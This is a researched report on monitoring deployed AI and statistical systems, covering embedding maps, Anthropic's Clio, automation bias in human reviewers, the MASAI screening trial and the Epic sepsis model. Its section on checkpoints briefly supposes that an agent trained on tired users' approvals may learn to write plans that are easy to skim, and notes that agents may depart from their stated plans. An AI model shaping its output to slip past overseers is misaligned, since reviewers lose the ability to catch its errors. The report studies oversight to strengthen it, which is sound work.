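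Both methods usually involve some randomness, so two runs on the same data can give different maps. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets with the default settings. The maps hardly changed for some datasets, but for others the number of visible clusters differed from run to run.

A map can be stable across runs and still be wrong. When the researchers ran UMAP on pure random noise, it produced almost the same dense and sparse patches every time, although the patches meant nothing. They suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run and plotting each point's median position across runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened such false patterns without greatly harming the map in other ways.

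### Gaps and outliers

The gap between two groups on a t-SNE map doesn't show how different they are. In the example with three neighbours, suppose we add 100 to every squared distance in the data. The distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4, so the three claims are now almost equally far away. But the shares stay the same, because adding 100 multiplies every term by the same factor, so t-SNE draws the same map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could equally have come from data with hardly any clustering.

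t-SNE can also hide outliers. One test used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The frauds were far from the other cases in the original data, and PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. This happens because step 1 assigns shares from every case to other cases, even when the case is very remote, so t-SNE has to place it near something. An insurer should not rely on a t-SNE map to find unusual claims.

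A few points can also change the whole picture. When Bergam and colleagues added one point in the middle of 400 others, the two clear clusters on the t-SNE map disappeared. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so t-SNE gave it much of the weight when placing them. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

### The dispute over maps of cells

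Geneticists often use t-SNE and UMAP to plot thousands of cells by gene activity, but disagree about whether they should. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the plot. On average, fewer than 14 were the same. Groups whose cells were all close together in the data also looked as spread out on the plot as groups whose cells were all far apart.

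They then wrote a program that forces the data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good when researchers explore data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to measuring only distances, because biologists mostly use the maps to find groups. A cell's neighbours matched its type more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, but less than 62% of the time on the elephant and PCA maps. Most of these types came from clustering algorithms, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated cells of known types led to the same conclusion.

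The two sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should take measurements from them. They disagree about whether a map is a good place to look for ideas. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review also co-written by Kobak, mentions useful discoveries, such as clusters of retracted papers on a map of abstracts. These examples show that a map can lead to a real finding, but not how many other patterns turned out to be false.

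*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which presents software for displaying these distortions, adds that the maps can fail to show differences in density. For an operator, the evidence comes to this:

| On a t-SNE or UMAP map | What it suggests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Two points side by side | The cases are probably of a similar kind | That they are nearest neighbours in the data |
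| A gap between two groups | The groups may differ | How much they differ |
| A group that covers a large area | Little by itself | How varied its cases are |
| No isolated points | Little by itself | That the data contain no outliers |

### Comparing old and new data on a map

Lause and colleagues replied only to the argument about the elephant. Other results from Chari and Pachter matter more for monitoring, because they concern comparing two batches on one map. In one dataset, the two batches were well mixed in the original data but looked more separate on the map. When the same data were scaled differently, the batches were partly separate but looked well mixed on the map. A group that seemed to exist in only one batch could also disappear when the number of neighbours was changed from 5 to 50.

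A new kind of data may not stand out when UMAP places it on an existing map. This method is appealing for monitoring because the old points stay where they are. But when Chari and Pachter placed uniformly distributed random points on a map made from cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. If the insurer began to receive claims for boats, an old map of car claims could likewise scatter them among the familiar groups.

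It is better to draw one map of old and new claims together, with the points coloured by date, than to draw a new map every day, because the groups may move between maps even if the claims haven't changed. If a group consists mostly of new claims, the insurer should check in the original embeddings whether those claims' nearest neighbours are also new, and then read some of the claims.

### Studies of people using displays

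*Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (Olson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few controlled studies of whether people can find changes with such displays. The researchers asked 60 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to find differences between two sets of photographs of faces. In one task, glasses, smiles and neckties had become more common, and in the other, hats and facial hair. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes per task and could give up to five answers.

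The display put similar old and new photographs side by side, with the most suspicious at the top. Participants started either from one suspicious photograph and its nearest neighbours or from a ready-made group of photographs. The software measured similarity using either the features of a general image classifier or those of a network trained to tell how the two sets differed. The table shows how many of the 15 participants found each change.

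| Display | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, general features | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Groups, general features | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| One photograph, features trained on the shift | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Groups, features trained on the shift | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Nearly all of the 60 participants noticed the hats, but only 9 noticed the neckties. The display that started from one photograph and used the specially trained features worked best overall. In the first task, participants with this display gave correct answers 85% of the time, compared with 35% to 48% for the others. But even they found only about half of the changes.

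The differences between displays are less certain than the table suggests. Olson and colleagues ran 30 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Six were significant at the 5% level, and about one or two would be expected by chance. They also never showed participants two sets without a difference, which matters because an operator looks at a dashboard on many days when nothing has changed. People who expect to find something tend to name something, and participants using the less successful displays gave between 1 and 1.8 wrong answers each on average.

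Other displays are meant to find groups of cases that a model handles badly. *Slice discovery* software sorts a model's errors into groups of similar images, and a person tries to describe what each group has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this with 15 participants and found preliminary evidence that it may work better than looking at a random sample of errors. However, a description that fitted most images in a group didn't always identify a real weakness. For example, even if most of the insurer's misclassified claims have blurred photographs, the classifier may still handle most blurred photographs correctly. The staff need to check its error rate on all blurred photographs before concluding that blur is the problem.

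*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020) presents a complete monitoring display. An analyst looks at a line chart to see when the data changed, then at a scatter plot to see where and why. The analyst can select the new cases on the plot, train an additional model on them and check whether the predictions improve.

*Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) reports how 12 experts rated the usefulness and ease of use of another system's displays. Such ratings show whether experts like a display, but not whether they would notice a change with it or how often they would see one that isn't there. None of these studies followed operators monitoring a live system for weeks.

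### Clio and labelled groups of text

A map of thousands of letters is hard to use if the analyst has to open each point to find out what it is. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that the AI company Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant Claude. It gives names to groups of conversations, so analysts can look for patterns without reading individual ones:

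1. **Summarise.** A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. **Group.** Software turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with *k-means*. This method starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats.
3. **Name.** A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
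4. **Arrange.** The system collects similar groups under broader headings, in several levels.
5. **Explore.** Analysts browse the groups as a tree or on a two-dimensional map, and can colour them by properties such as language or growth.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy on harmful topics was 84%. In a manual check of real conversations, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there.

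The 94% probably overstates how well Clio would find an unknown problem. The researchers supplied the 20 correct headings, so Clio only had to match its own small groups to them. Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, which may have made them easier for it to summarise.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts the model to leave private details out of the summaries and group descriptions. It also discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a language model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a language-model auditor with 98% accuracy on a separate test set found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could still be extracted from such descriptions, so operators shouldn't treat these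 safeguards as a guarantee.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam this way. Each conversation looked harmless, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic.

Clio also helped Anthropic check its other monitors. The researchers asked Claude to rate how worrying conversations were, and compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

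These cases show that Clio can find real problems, but they don't show what share of such problems it finds. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't suited to finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that something isn't happening.

The insurer could use the same method on its decision letters by asking a language model for the reason each letter gives and how that reason fits the claim file. At the prices in the Clio paper, about $49 per 100,000 conversations, processing 1,000 letters would cost about 50 cents a day, although long claim files would cost more. A group called "refuses hail damage under the flood exclusion" would be obvious if it contained 300 letters. But if the insurer discarded groups with fewer than 50 letters, and two letters a day contained this mistake, the group would not appear for 25 days.

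### Choosing a display for the insurer

| The insurer's question | Display | What to do before acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Has one feature changed, and when? | Daily histograms | Check how the pipeline recorded it |
| Do two features relate differently? | Scatter plot of old and new claims | Compare the correlations |
| Has the overall pattern of the features changed? | PCA plot with fixed axes | Check the directions the plot leaves out |
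| Has a new kind of claim file appeared? | Several t-SNE or UMAP maps of old and new files together | Compare neighbours in the embeddings and read some files |
| Does the same mistake occur in many letters? | Labelled groups of letters | Read a sample from the group |
| Is this particular letter wrong? | None of these | Compare the letter with the policy and the claim file |

The histograms are quick enough to check every morning. The maps take longer to draw and are easier to misread, so the insurer should save them for when an alarm has gone off or customers have started to complain, and someone has time to read the claims the dots represent.

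## Experiments on human reviewers

In planning its 50 daily reviews, the insurer assumed that staff would catch 70% of the errors they read and wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions. In experiments, both rates depend heavily on the task, how good the machine is and what the reviewer sees before deciding.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, as happens at the insurer's checkpoint.

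*Hedges' g* allows results from different tasks to be compared. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 6 points and a loss of about 2. The second comparison is strict because an operator may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better.

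The result depended mostly on which of them was better. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the machine was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the machine's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
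| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Human review produced 17 more correct answers for every 100 birds, but 4 fewer for every 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another, simpler reason is that an accurate machine leaves few errors to correct and many right answers that people can change to wrong ones. That is why the insurer would end the day with more wrong decisions if its staff reviewed all 1,000 outputs.

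Combinations showed a performance loss on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), such as approving or rejecting a claim, and an apparent gain on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in real workplaces.

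A later trial with a language model fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and can't rule out a modest benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 helped doctors somewhat with decisions about patient care.

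### Wrong suggestions

Researchers measure automation bias by giving reviewers wrong suggestions on purpose. Human checkpoints exist for cases where the machine is wrong, and an average score doesn't show what reviewers do in those cases.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

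| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Sánchez adds that the experiment used no real AI system, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced people, but a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

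*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how the same nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When the AI system marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so it remains uncertain whether experience completely protects readers from being misled by the AI.

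An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

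This matters for the random sample of unflagged claims that the insurer uses to estimate what its monitor misses. If staff know that the monitor passed a claim, they may read it less carefully and underestimate how much the monitor misses. If the sample contains 9 errors, reviewers who catch 71% of errors would find about 6, while those who catch 39% would find only 3 or 4. The insurer should therefore mix flagged and unflagged claims in one queue and hide whether each claim was flagged until the reviewer has decided.

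### Language-model output

A language model's advice comes as fluent text, and checking it can take as much work as reaching a conclusion independently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI would still follow wrong advice. The 44 doctors worked on six written cases. Some could consult ordinary model suggestions, while the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases and reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that such a course isn't enough to prevent these mistakes, but it can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

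People may treat wrong advice similarly whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, and that non-specialists and junior trainees accept more wrong advice.

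Reviewers do better when they know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from medical appointments, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong dose at once. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. The insurer's reviewers could similarly miss that a refusal letter leaves out how to appeal, so a checklist of required contents may help more than another reading.

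*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on how experienced developers review the work of AI agents, which write and run code in many steps. The developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but a reviewer who relies on them will miss any step where the agent departed from its plan and any fault that the tests don't cover.

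### A trial of routing by risk score

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether a machine's score can safely direct human attention. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the alternative:

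1. **Score.** An AI system gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. **Route.** One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. **Read.** The radiologist sees the score and first reads the images without further help. For scores of 8 to 10, the system then marks suspicious areas.
4. **Decide.** The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the 1% with the highest risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

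The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment in both arms of the trial. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which arm's images they would read.

The cancer and workload figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

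| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

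Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The higher sensitivity doesn't show that the additional detections were beneficial either, because every additional cancer found by screening raises it, whether or not that cancer would have caused harm.

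The trial also does not show which part of the procedure helped. Routing explains the lower workload, but the additional cancers detected may be due to the marks, the visible scores or the instruction to recall the top 1%. A radiologist also read every examination, whereas the insurer would rely much more heavily on the score, leaving about 950 of its 1,000 claims unread.

### How well the score concentrated the cancers

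In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of 39,996 women in the AI arm, only 7% of examinations had a score of 10, but these included 208 of the 244 cancers found (85%). Routing could save so much work because the cancers were concentrated in so few examinations. Similarly, the insurer's hypothetical monitor flags 67 of 1,000 outputs, which include 90% of the errors.

However, the 85% includes only cancers that radiologists found. In earlier studies of past mammograms that used the same version of the software, 87% to 90% of cancers found by screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The score was much better at picking out cancers that people noticed than those they missed, though some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time. The insurer would probably overrate its monitor for the same reason if it judged the monitor only by errors that staff found.

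The trial used one reading centre, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A company with newly hired reviewers can't assume that one of them will do as well as two did before.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Reviewers encounter far more errors in experiments on automation bias than in ordinary work. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in normal screening. Frequent errors may make reviewers more alert, so such an experiment could overestimate the catch rate at a checkpoint where errors are rare.

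In MASAI, radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, about one in 5,000. At Lång and colleagues' assumed speed of 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer found. The designers expected radiologists who knew that the risk was low to raise fewer false alarms, but this knowledge could also make them miss more cancers. Although the trial's overall results are reassuring, they don't isolate the effect of telling radiologists that an examination is low-risk.

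Time pressure could matter as much as rarity. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. At that speed, reviewing all 1,000 of the insurer's letters would take 75 hours a day. Two people working 7.5 hours each would have 54 seconds per letter, which is enough time to approve it but hardly enough to compare it with the policy and the claim file.

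Most of the experiments are too short to show what happens over a long shift. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial had six cases and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had 50. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Some of their evidence comes from users' own accounts, which make the problem plausible but can't show how quickly the catch rate falls. MASAI took place during ordinary screening over 20 months, so its results include any effect of the radiologists' tiredness, but it didn't compare the start of a session with the end.

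### Attempts to improve review

*Answering first* means reviewers record their own decision before seeing the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming a view. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. At the insurer, a reviewer would have to decide a claim from the file alone, which takes longer than approving a finished letter.

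Reviewers who answer before seeing the machine's output can still defer to it when they revise. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered with AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. The insurer should therefore store both the first and the revised answer. The first is an independent judgement to compare with the machine's, and the difference between the two shows how much the machine's output changed the reviewer's answer.

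*Explanations* made no significant difference across the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, and neither did displays of the machine's confidence. An explanation can even increase trust in a wrong answer, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that other software computes after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can verify it quickly. "Clause 9.4 excludes hail" is easy to check if the letter links to the clause, whereas "the pattern of this claim suggests fraud" gives the reviewer nothing to look up.

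*Planted errors* measure attention directly. The insurer could put two deliberately wrong letters among the day's 50 and remove them before any letters are sent. If staff caught 28 of 40 in 20 days, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 83%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose tracking review times, since faster reviews with the same approval rate may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But practice also makes people faster, and planted errors can help the insurer tell which is the cause. Staff may see this monitoring as surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge performance.

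*Second readers* find more, but they require many additional readings. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which reading every mammogram twice found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. If two of the insurer's reviewers each independently catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. But with only 50 readings available for the insurer's 67 flagged cases, reading 25 random cases twice catches about 6 errors, while reading 50 once catches about 9. A second reading is worthwhile only where the first is likely to miss a serious error, which is why MASAI reserved it for the highest scores.

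The second reader can also be a machine, as long as the human doesn't see its answer first. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. One radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. The insurer could use a similar process by having staff judge each claim without seeing the fraud score, and sending the claim to a colleague if their judgment and the score disagree.

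The evidence is strongest for using a score to allocate readers, although MASAI tested this together with marks and visible scores. Evidence also supports hiding the machine's answer at first. Planted errors can reveal a bad checkpoint, but they improve it only if the insurer acts on the result.

### Whether checkpoints give false assurance

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms give false assurance, because people often can't do what the rules expect and an overseer's presence makes a flawed algorithm seem safer than it is. In a position paper on AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a machine weakens the abilities the job requires, because people who seldom do the work themselves lose practice and stop following the details. This leaves them least prepared when the machine fails. Researchers have looked for such a loss of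 skill in clinics.

They add that if a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has already happened on a large scale.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long task. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they answer that a tired person may not read them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how large the effect is at a well-designed checkpoint.

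The opposing view is that the design of the checkpoint decides the result. In MASAI, the radiologist looked for one kind of problem, could inspect any marked area directly, and had a colleague's help where the risk was highest. Sánchez suggests that AI support helps in such cases because the output is easy to check, but notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly. At the insurer, a reviewer can confirm within seconds whether clause 9.4 exists, but may need days to find out whether a garage invoice is genuine. The same person could therefore check the letter effectively but be almost no help in checking the fraud score.

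The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend better design. The evidence supports Green's objection to counting a reviewer as a safeguard without measuring what the reviewer catches, but it doesn't support giving up on reviewers. How long a good checkpoint stays good remains an open question. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe, and most of the MASAI radiologists had years of experience. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the insurer's staff decided some claims this way every month, the insurer could later compare those decisions with the correct labels to see whether the staff's own judgement was getting worse.

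## Measurements of deployed systems

In a live system, errors occur at their natural rate, and staff change what they do in response to the system's output. Some of the most detailed measurements come from hospitals, which can compare a model's scores with what later happened to the patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies many US hospitals with software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert if the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

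Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alerts seldom identified a patient the doctors had overlooked.

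Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but a model that detects sepsis when the doctor does gives the doctor no warning.

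The result also came from a single hospital system. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which examined why the model worked better in some hospitals than in others.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after the first case, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

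Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in the number of alerts. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients.

The researchers didn't measure whether the additional alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients were in danger, so the model may have correctly flagged them as deteriorating, even if the usual treatment for bacterial sepsis didn't suit them. The alert count alone isn't enough to tell whether the model got worse or the patients were sicker, just as the insurer's 500 claims with a zero history have several possible causes.

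The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. It could pause them without knowing the cause because the volume of alerts was itself a problem for staff.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version produced the live alerts, while the old one ran in the background with its scores hidden from staff.

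Two other groups ran the new version silently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, where the model was trained locally. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays at the three Tufts hospitals, where the model had no local training.

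| Setting | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | Old | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Old, silent | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | New, live | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | New, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts, 2024 | New, silent | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

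The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. The insurer has the same base-rate problem with its flagged claims.

The researchers set the 60% in the two middle rows themselves, by choosing a threshold for each health system that would catch this share. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

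The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their blood count results came back, because the model isn't reliable that early. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into this group. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Live use can also distort the results. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert may lead a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. This could inflate only the new version's results, because nobody saw the old version's scores. But if an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version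 went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

The silent study at Mass General Brigham avoided both problems, and its AUC was similar. But the AUC depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three official definitions.

Dutta and colleagues also excluded all scores generated after a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common blood test when sepsis is suspected. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of the model's apparent performance came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. In the four health systems, a somewhat different check, based on the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, lowered the AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. It therefore remains unclear how much the model adds to a doctor's judgement.

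### Counting patients or counting alerts

The AUCs in the table use one score per hospital stay, although a patient who stays for ten hours receives about 40. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This common method ignores false alerts from earlier in a septic patient's stay. The AUCs are also higher because most patients without sepsis went home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, and so had little time to trigger a false alert.

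When the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when they counted patients.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation that silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. This result is a reason for caution about muting, which the study of four health systems recommends. In that study, muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

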